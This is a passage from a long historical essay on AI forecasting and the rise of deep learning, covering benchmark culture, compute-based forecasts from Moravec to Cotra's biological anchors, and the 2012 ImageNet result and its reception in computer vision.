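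Funding could take a long time to recover. In 1969 Pierce, the Bell Labs director, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson say that, apart from one more attempt in the early 1970s, his criticism largely ended funders' interest in computing with language until 1986. A sensible researcher would have learned from this to promise less, whatever they privately believed.

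These failures are weak evidence about scaling, however. Most of the promises concerned programs whose knowledge people had to write in by hand. Roger Schank objected that expert systems could not generalise, because an engineer had to enter every relationship separately. A faster computer would not speed up that work. Much of the computing power that governments paid for went into machines for logic programming, which were poorly suited to neural networks. Neural networks had also failed to fulfil a promise, since *Science* had suggested in the 1950s that Rosenblatt's Perceptron might eventually translate languages. But AlexNet had 60 million parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as the Perceptron, so we can infer very little about later networks from the Perceptron's failure.

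### Contests on single tasks

The loss of trust also changed how researchers judged each other's work. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with little money to spend, proposed giving grants to whichever team's program scored highest on data it had not seen before. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical one from BBN Technologies, of the same general type as IBM's. Linguists had dismissed this type of system as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise, the statistical system won narrowly. It won decisively the following year, when five more teams competed.

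These contests, called benchmarks, spread through the field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes their standard form as a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a way of scoring, and a public ranking. Benchmarks took few resources to run and settled arguments that had gone on for decades. They also made the work narrower, and no ranking gave credit for generality. Koch and Peterson report that a record score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the usual requirement for getting a paper into the main conferences. A graduate student with three years of funding could publish by slightly improving the best existing method, but not by working on one that might win in fifteen years.

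McCarthy complained about the effect on chess research. Researchers had meant to study chess as geneticists study fruit flies, but he said it was "as if the geneticists after 1910 had organized fruit fly races" and bred flies to win them.

This is an odd reason to doubt computing power, because it is about careers and implies nothing about what computers can do. Benchmarks made long-term bets unattractive, but they also let an unfashionable method win publicly, as statistical speech recognition did in 1987 and AlexNet did in 2012. Koch and Peterson themselves say that many approaches competed in the 1990s and 2000s, and that other methods faded only after 2013.

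A less obvious drawback of benchmarks was that they kept the amount of data fixed. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final scores largely replaced these graphs. The tables showed which method was ahead, but not how fast each one improved with more data.

### How a method that scales can look worst

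An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a hand-designed method and a general learning method both make fewer errors as their compute, C, grows:

hand-designed: error = 0.30 × C^−0.05

general: error = 0.90 × C^−0.15

The general method starts out three times as bad, but its error falls faster because its exponent is larger. (Researchers later fitted curves of roughly this shape to real systems.)

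| Compute C | Hand-designed error | General error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 59,049 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The curves cross where the two errors are equal. Dividing one error by the other gives C^0.10 = 3, so C = 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the field can use C = 100 today and its compute doubles every two years, reaching that point takes a little over nine doublings, or about 18 years, and the hand-designed method wins every benchmark until then.

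In a draft essay, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* (gwern), Branwen uses this pattern to explain the whole period. With little compute and little data, a researcher can always do better by building in prior knowledge, so the general method does worst early on. Few people then work on it, so it improves slowly and looks even more useless. Experiments cost less as hardware gets cheaper, but by then nobody takes the projections seriously. The right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of earlier decades, but finding them would have taken many failed prototypes on the same machines. Branwen thinks this cycle ended only when a single graphics card was enough both to run the failed experiments and to set a record.

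This fits the digit and traffic-sign results well. Branwen goes further and says the trap was unavoidable and neural networks could not have won decades earlier in any version of history. That claim is much harder to support, because it requires knowing what a well-funded programme would have found.

### Was the doubt reasonable?

Supporters of any failing method can claim to be in this trap, but most methods that do badly on small problems also do badly on large ones. A 1996 AI textbook named symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life as the three main approaches to the field, with artificial life broadly defined to include evolving programs and insect-like robots. Artificial life later faded as a separate discipline. A reader of that textbook had no obvious way to tell which of the three would benefit most from a million times more computing power.

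Measuring the rate of improvement would have been of limited help, because an error in the exponent can greatly change the predicted crossing. In the invented example, suppose that a researcher at C = 100 correctly measures the general method's error as 0.45 but estimates the exponent as 0.15 when it is really 0.10. The researcher would predict a crossing at about C = 59,000, but the true crossing would be at about 35 million. If the curve flattens out beyond the range of the experiments, the crossing never happens. Such errors were likely because results varied with a network's random starting point. Branwen, who is usually willing to trust a trend on a graph, cannot remember seeing any graph for neural networks that he should have believed.

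So it was reasonable to doubt any particular method, but that does not mean the field divided its effort well. In another invented example, one unpromising method in twenty eventually outperforms the rest by a wide margin. Someone who dismisses all twenty is right about nineteen of them, but a funder who spends a little on each does better in the long run. The Canadian programme that Hinton led was a small bet of roughly this kind, and there were few others.

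### Early results with large amounts of data

At least one study had graphed how performance improved with more data, though not for deep networks. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft published it in 2001 as *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They trained several simple learning methods to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Any well-edited text supplies correct examples for free, so they could train on up to a billion words, about a thousand times the usual amount. All the methods were still improving at the largest size. Their ranking changed as the data grew, so a researcher who compared them on a million words could have picked the wrong one. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between inventing algorithms and collecting data.

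Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued more broadly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple models with a great deal of data usually beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already transcribed and translated huge amounts of material for their own purposes, which gave researchers ready-made examples.

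Both papers contain part of the later argument for scaling, but they were about data more than compute, and about fairly simple statistical methods. They also dealt with tasks where correct answers were easy to obtain, which was not true of most tasks in 2001. A reader could accept everything in both papers, conclude that spelling checkers and translators would keep improving, and still agree with McCarthy about general AI.

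### Three later diagnoses

By 2019 neural networks had won many of these contests, and researchers were arguing about why it had taken so long. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), known for his work on programs that learn by trial and reward, blamed researchers' habit of working as if the available computation would stay constant, when it grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. He argued that building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but later stops helping and can get in the way. Methods that use far more computation for search or learning then overtake it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

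The mechanism is plausible, and the 18-year wait in the invented example shows how it could mislead sensible people. The evidence is less convincing, because Sutton chose four cases in which computation won and did not count the computation-heavy methods that failed. He recalls that when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers who had tried to encode human understanding objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy. He calls them bad losers, but their objection had some merit, because the program could do very little besides play chess.

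Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. People had designed convolutional networks so that the networks would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues had said in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* that their early network needed little preparation of the data but had a highly constrained design, made specifically for the task. People also choose and label the training images, which Brooks considered another way of putting human knowledge into the system.

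Sutton had already allowed for convolution and a few similar assumptions, so he and Brooks partly disagree about how much built-in knowledge is too much. Brooks's examples do not contradict Sutton's historical claim, which requires only that methods with less built-in knowledge kept overtaking methods with more.

Brooks also objected to the amount of electricity and money required. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, he wrote, against 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He added that some computer architects now expected the computation on a single chip to double every twenty years instead of every year. His point about who could afford training has held up well, and Koch and Peterson likewise describe power in the field passing to large technology firms. As with the worry about clock speeds, one reply to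 the chip forecast is that a laboratory can buy more chips.

Hooker instead points to the "hardware lottery", her term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors handled logical rules well but were poor at the large multiplications that neural networks need. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited rules. Designing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years, so researchers treated hardware as something to work around. Hooker calls it a fluke that graphics cards turned out to be good for training neural networks.

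This partly excuses the doubters, who were judging neural networks on machines poorly suited to them. It also means the alternative history that Branwen rules out may have been possible, since somebody could have built suitable chips sooner. Bell Labs and others made some around 1990, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them.

Hooker's argument is also a reason for caution about the methods that succeeded. She describes capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that now dominate. They may simply be a worse idea, but she admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The same difficulty applies to neural networks, whose success could owe as much to the chips that gamers had paid for as to the generality of the method.

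## Who forecast AI from computing power, and how did their forecasts turn out?

While most of the field waited for new ideas, a few people believed that AI mainly lacked computing power, and that anyone who could predict the price of computers could roughly predict AI. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much calculation the human brain does each second.
2. Work out how quickly calculation is getting cheaper.
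3. Choose a budget and find the year in which it will buy as much calculation as the brain does.
4. Add time for people to write or train the programs.

The third step gives a date for a powerful enough machine, but predicting when general AI will arrive also requires the fourth step, which forecasters often left vague.

### Moravec's forecast for 1986

Hans Moravec came to the method through robot vision. As McCarthy's student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he found that the laboratory's main computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compared this computer with the brain in two ways.

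His first estimate was based on vision. He assumed that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each of ten images a second, for a total of 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10 would have taken 160 seconds to do one of them, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to about 100,000 because a program could ignore parts of a picture. For his second estimate, he compared how many different states the brain and the computer could reach in a given time, treating each neuron as a switch that can flip a thousand times a second. By this measure the brain was about a million times more powerful, and he used that figure.

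The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. In 1976, Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as manufacturers put cheap processors into washing machines and cars, and then tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a small computer almost as good as a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. He expected $1 million to buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by 1986, "putting human equivalence within reach". In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still predicted human equivalence in ten years.

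McCarthy replied in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the field's ideas would be enough even with a thousand times more power than Moravec wanted, though he conceded that the shortest route to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also proposed a test of whether only speed was missing. On Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if only speed was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, only very slowly.

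The challenge was fair, but Moravec's 1976 essay contains part of an answer. It says that more computing power would let researchers try out competing programs and learn from the results. If each attempt takes two days, someone who needs a thousand attempts to find a program that works would spend five years on them.

The price forecast failed anyway. By Moravec's later figures, $1,000 bought about a million instructions a second in 1990, roughly the speed of the PDP-10. He had thought that $1,000 almost bought that speed in 1976, so he had probably overestimated how fast the cheap machines were.

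### The retina estimate

In *Mind Children*, a book published in 1988, Moravec started again from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which scientists understood better than most of the nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out a revised version. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

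1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. The 1988 estimate was 10 trillion. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled up by the number of neurons, but later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

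Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, it did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of how much brainpower Kasparov could apply.

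Moravec also explained why computers had become so much faster without producing general AI. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers grew about 100,000 times, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second because research groups had used the progress to buy cheaper machines, moving from million-dollar computers to $10,000 workstations. After 1990 their computers got faster, reaching 500 million instructions a second by 1998, and programs that learned to read print or recognise speech improved too. His explanation works well for the years before 1990 but less well for the next two decades, when researchers did get faster machines and most still expected general AI to be far off.

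### How much the date depends on the inputs

In 1999, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gave the speed of a fast desktop computer as a billion instructions a second, which left a gap of 100,000 times. To find how long the gap takes to close, count the doublings needed and multiply by the time each one takes:

years = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A gap of 100,000 takes about 16.6 doublings. The table shows the result for this and two other gaps.

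| Power per dollar doubles every | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 100,000 | Gap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| 18 months | 20 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| 30 months | 33 years | 42 years | 50 years |

So a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only five years at the 18-month pace, or about eight at the 30-month pace. The pace matters more. Counting from 1999, the middle column gives 2016, 2024 or 2041, depending on the pace. Moravec believed computers were doubling in power every 12 months in the late 1990s, but his forecast that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s fits the 18-month pace better.

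This makes the method seem more reliable than it is. An error of a factor of ten hardly matters, but the right figure could be a billion times higher than Moravec's, which would add 45 years at one doubling every 18 months.

### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach from Moravec to Kurzweil and Shane Legg, and reports that around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg were already predicting general AI for the late 2020s.

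Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, kept his forecast on his blog and reviewed it at the end of the year. On 31 December 2011 he left it unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year (the mode) and 2028 as the mean. The forecast was a log-normal distribution, whose long tail of later dates pulls the mean past the mode. The odds would reach even by about 2027. Legg assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would interfere.

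He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" sooner, within eight years. This would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple problems that were new to it. By the end of 2019 neural networks had learned each of these basic skills, but mostly as separate systems, so whether he was right depends on how strictly one requires a single system.

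Legg's main forecast is still unresolved. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies the 2028 date to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His forecast has barely changed since 2011 if he meant minimal AGI then, but it is now several years later if he meant full AGI.

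### What arrived on time

The dated hardware forecasts are the easiest to score.

| Forecast | What it promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | The brain's rate for $1 million by 1986 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million before 2010 | Reached in 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same for $1,000 by 2030 | Reached by 2020, in graphics cards |
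| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion instructions a second in a home computer before 2030 | Close by 2020, counting graphics cards |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robot brains that start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | Open |

The 2004 machine was a set of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech connected, and Moravec reported it himself. Nvidia's RTX 3080 is a fair example of the home computer. This graphics card went on sale in 2020 at $699 and can do about 30 trillion floating-point operations a second. These are peak speeds at a narrow kind of arithmetic, so they make the forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was. Moravec also called for 100 terabytes of memory to match the brain's connections, and the card has 10 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of that amount.

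He also predicted the order of progress. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The lower part of this order has held up well. But by the early 2020s programs could hold fluent conversations while robots were still clumsy with their hands, so at least the conversational part of social interaction seems to have been easier than he thought.

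### Cheaper machines and bigger budgets

Moravec's 1998 article was badly wrong in predicting that AI would have to wait for $1,000 hardware. The biggest supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. But he thought nobody would use such a machine to make one artificial person when ordinary people cost so little to employ.

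Yet the same article contains a reason somebody might pay. Moravec pointed out that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned. He imagined large computers at a factory training a program once and sending copies to many cheaper robots. A company that can sell a million copies has good reason to spend tens of millions on the original, and AI companies later spent far more than that.

The early forecasters mostly assumed a fixed budget and falling prices. If spending also grows, the two growth factors multiply. When computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a fixed budget buys about 1.6 times as much each year. If a buyer also triples the budget every year, the amount of calculation grows 4.8 times a year, and a 100,000-fold gap closes in a little over seven years instead of 25. Nobody can keep up that growth indefinitely, since by then the annual budget is about 3,300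 times its original size, and a $1,000 purchase has become one of $3.3 million.

### The argument over what Moravec had predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, made the most sustained attack on the method. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that brains and computers use resources differently, so how much a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computation needed depends on how good the program is, and could range from far less than the brain uses to more than anyone could ever buy. He also expected that if existing approaches hadn't succeeded well before mid-century, researchers would have found new ones by then.

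Carl Shulman, an AI forecasting researcher, replied in the discussion below the essay that AI progress has depended on computing power, research effort and time. He argued that forecasters should study computing power most closely because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, and research effort by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, answered that a constant number of researchers can still produce steadily better algorithms. She also doubted that the older methods could match the newer ones, even with far more computing power.

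Evidence from chess collected by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, partly supports both Shulman and Yudkowsky. Later software would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, and later hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than a thousand. But the old software could not have reached the 2015 standard of play however long it ran. Shulman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect more computing power to bring progress, but one can't infer from it how much power is enough, which was Yudkowsky's main point.

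Much of the discussion was about Moravec. Yudkowsky had presented him as predicting general AI for about 2010, and cited this as an early failure of the method. Branwen answered that Moravec had predicted only that cheap hardware equal to the brain would arrive in the 2020s, and had not said how long research would take after that. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have changed his argument between his 1988 and 1998 forecasts, once the first began to look doubtful.

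In the 1988 passage that Christiano quoted, Moravec wrote that a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain would be available before 2010 "if this rate of improvement were to continue". This hardware forecast came true. Christiano read the surrounding text as predicting that the great changes from AI would come sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, found that Moravec also predicted in the same book that a robot "in half a century" would reason much better than people and see and move about as well as they do, which on that reading sets the deadline at about 2038. The simple claim that Moravec predicted general AI for 2010 still circulates, including on the *AI Futures* page.

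On the 2010 date, the quoted passages support Moravec's defenders. But Branwen's reading is a little too generous, because Moravec treated hardware as more than one requirement among several. In a preview chapter from his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". Yudkowsky could have made his case with the 1976 essay, where the hardware date itself was wrong.

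### Cotra's biological anchors

The essay also attacked a newer and much more detailed forecast. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec had asked how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does, whereas Cotra asked how much total calculation it would take to train such a system, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

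She made several guesses at the total, which she called anchors, and took a weighted average. Some started from the brain's computing rate and varied the length of the tasks the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Longer tasks need more training because the system has to calculate for longer before it gets feedback on its performance. The most extreme anchor counted all the calculation done by animals' brains throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

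Cotra then projected "effective compute", the amount of calculation a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it. It grows when hardware gets cheaper, developers spend more or algorithms improve. The forecast was around 2050, but by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, returned to the model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card by John Crox that compared the older forecasts with figures from the research group Epoch. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander gives the older forecast as 3.6, but this seems to be a slip, since the factors he lists multiply to about 2.4. The largest error was in algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was about 3.

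A simplified calculation shows the effect. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Kokotajlo reported that Cotra gave even odds that 10³⁵ would be enough for AI able to transform the world, using the methods of 2020. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 10¹². At a constant rate of growth, the time needed is the logarithm of 10¹² divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

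| Affordable calculation, growth per year | Efficiency of algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 2051 |
| 1.85 times | 3 times | 5.6 times | 2036 |
| 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 10.7 times | 2032 |

The first row is close to Cotra's published result, and the last is close to the 2030 date that Crox got by putting Epoch's figures into a later version of the model. Correcting only the figure for algorithms moves the date by 15 years, and correcting only the growth in affordable computation moves it by 13, though Alexander mainly blames the algorithms. Cotra was fairly close on prices and spending, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs, and small errors in the same direction compound over decades.

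Her figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition. It found that matching AlexNet's 2012 performance took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for general AI, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on an image benchmark. Without that adjustment, the simple calculation gives about 2044, still well short of the corrected date. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

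Her own tests of the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, had explained that the range was too narrow because the model used single values for quantities such as the pace of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the result was.

However, it is too early to say that Cotra's date was wrong, because Alexander compares it with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. He can check the growth of effective compute, but nobody has tested the 10³⁵. He supports the anchors mainly by pointing to how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. Yudkowsky objected to the 10³⁵ itself, so better estimates of growth do not resolve his objection. Alexander credits him with correctly expecting earlier dates, although so far they have moved earlier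 because deep learning has progressed faster, not because of the new approach that Yudkowsky thought might replace it.

### Which forecasters people remember

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg attract attention today partly because their dates still look possible. Suppose that in 1990 ten people had each picked a different decade of the 21st century, at random, for the arrival of general AI. If it arrives this century, one of them will be right. People will then want to know how that person made the forecast, and few will look up the other nine.

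The same selection applies to a single person's predictions. Readers in the 2020s have rediscovered Moravec's 1976 essay as an early argument for the importance of computing power, but the essay also contains the failed forecast for 1986. In 1998 he thought computers might soon double in power faster than once a year, and that chips would probably include a growing number of quantum components within about a decade. Neither happened. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating it to a computer, but people still typed most of it.

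Moravec's record is still better than luck would explain. In 1988 he predicted when computers would reach a certain speed at each of two prices, and they met both targets before his deadlines. This is good evidence that he understood the hardware trend, but much weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive, because that also depends on how long research takes once the hardware is cheap, and he never explained how he estimated that.

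## What did deep learning change between 2012 and 2019, and what did it leave in doubt?

In October 2012, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards won a public image-recognition contest by an unusually wide margin. Within about two years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and by the end of the decade almost everyone in AI accepted that these networks worked on hard practical tasks. Far fewer accepted that scaling them was enough for general AI. Some of the people behind deep learning's success said publicly that it needed something more.

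### A dataset that seemed too large

The contest used pictures from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li began building at Princeton in 2007. As a doctoral student she had assembled 9,000 images in 101 categories, and found that vision programs tended to do better with larger and more varied collections. She then came across an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and wanted ImageNet to cover all the common ones. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and that many people doubted existing algorithms could benefit from so many pictures.

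Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people anywhere to do small tasks, cut this to two years, with three people looking at each picture. The finished collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. In 2009 the main computer vision conference accepted Li's paper about it, but only as a poster.

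To attract interest, Li turned a smaller version of ImageNet into an annual contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li started to wonder whether her critics had been right, and they probably were right about the methods then in use.

Graphics cards had a similarly slow start outside gaming. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use its cards for other kinds of calculation. Investors disliked the expense, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network for speech recognition. The results surprised Hinton so much that he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. Neither Nvidia's chief executive nor Li had neural networks in mind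 at the start.

### The 2012 contest

ImageNet (2012) gave entrants 1.2 million labelled training pictures in 1,000 categories. Their programs then had to classify 100,000 new pictures whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could list five categories for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if none matched the label. They allowed five because a photograph labelled "dog" might also show a ball, and they did not want to penalise a program for identifying the ball.

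Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network later named AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry. On 100,000 pictures that is about 10,900 fewer mistakes, and chance could account for only a few tenths of a percentage point of the gap.

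The 15.3% error rate slightly overstates how well the design performed, because the team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's pictures had an error rate of 18.2%. That was still eight points lower than the runner-up's, which also came from averaging several programs.

The 2010 test pictures allow another comparison, because the organisers had released their labels. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2% on them. Two more years of work with hand-designed features lowered this to 25.7%, and AlexNet reached 17.0%.

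AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the 60,000 in a similar network LeCun described in 1998. The team also changed the units so that each passed on its input if it was positive and output zero otherwise. The slope for an active unit is then exactly 1, so it does not shrink the error signal as the old S-shaped response did. A small test network with this change reached a set level of error six times faster.

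With so many parameters, the network could memorise its training pictures. The team made this harder by training it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. Training took five to six days.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also came close to the second claim, that performance improves predictably with scale. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics processors). By 2015 the error rate of such networks had fallen by another factor of three. But researchers had also added layers and improved the techniques and hardware, so the fall does not show how much scale alone contributed. The paper also gave no formula for predicting the improvement.

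### How computer vision changed its mind

Most vision researchers had believed that people must design a vision system carefully by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks. The reviewers reasoned that such a paper gave no insight into how to design a vision system, an objection that researchers could not answer by lowering the error rate.

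Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, was also a sceptic. By his account in Communications of the ACM, he told Hinton that convincing the vision community would take results on the real-world datasets it used. Vision researchers regarded the digit collection MNIST as a toy. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet. He was recalling it years later, and the story reflects well on him, but Hinton did produce the kind of result he had asked for.

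Krizhevsky presented the work at a workshop in Florence that October. According to Understanding AI, LeCun stood up afterwards and called it proof. Malik, who was also there, remembers that everybody was impressed but argued about how far the result would generalise. AlexNet had only named an object in each picture, and the method might not work for finding every object in a scene. They also questioned whether other groups could repeat the result. Some asked what guaranteed that training would find good settings, since it could end in a local minimum.

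Malik and three colleagues tested the first of these doubts on PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, review. In its detection task, a program has to draw a box around each object that belongs to one of 20 categories. Progress had been slow since 2010. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe their system, R-CNN, which works in four steps:

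1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of fixed size.
3. A network with AlexNet's design turns each square into 4,096 numbers that describe its contents.
4. A support vector machine for each category uses these numbers to decide whether the region contains, say, a car.

PASCAL had too few labelled boxes to train a network of this size. So the team first trained the network on the ImageNet contest pictures, which have no boxes, and then continued training it on the PASCAL pictures. The second stage added eight percentage points to the score.

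That score, called mean average precision, is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. R-CNN reached 53.7% on the 2010 test. An earlier system that used hand-designed features had reached 35.1%. About 3.5 points of the difference came from an extra step that adjusted the boxes. Both systems proposed regions in the same way, so most of the rest must have come from the features.

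It probably helped that a former sceptic had run the test, on a benchmark his own field had chosen. R-CNN also kept the region proposals and support vector machines, so a specialist could adopt the network without discarding everything else. Malik writes that the evidence was quite clear within a year or two, as students and companies got the same training methods to work in many settings. Vision researchers accepted neural networks because they worked, although nobody had a convincing proof that training would reliably find good weights. LeCun's reviewers could still have complained about the lack of insight.

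The next year almost every team in the ImageNet contest used neural networks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2017 many entrants had error rates of about 5%, and the organisers ended the contest. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* reports that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

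All of this concerned practical tasks, not general AI. About six weeks after the Florence workshop, *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff, 2012) described uses in drug development, marketing and law enforcement.

### The ten-year forecast for Go

Go gave specialists a single, clearly defined event to forecast. In 1997, two months after Deep Blue won at chess, an article in the *Times* said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. (Wei reproduces the passage in *Notch one more for computers*.) Deep Blue's kind of search was of little use in Go, because a player typically has about 250 legal moves, roughly seven times as many as in chess, and looking just two moves ahead means examining 62,500 positions. Chess programs can also roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go has no such shortcut.

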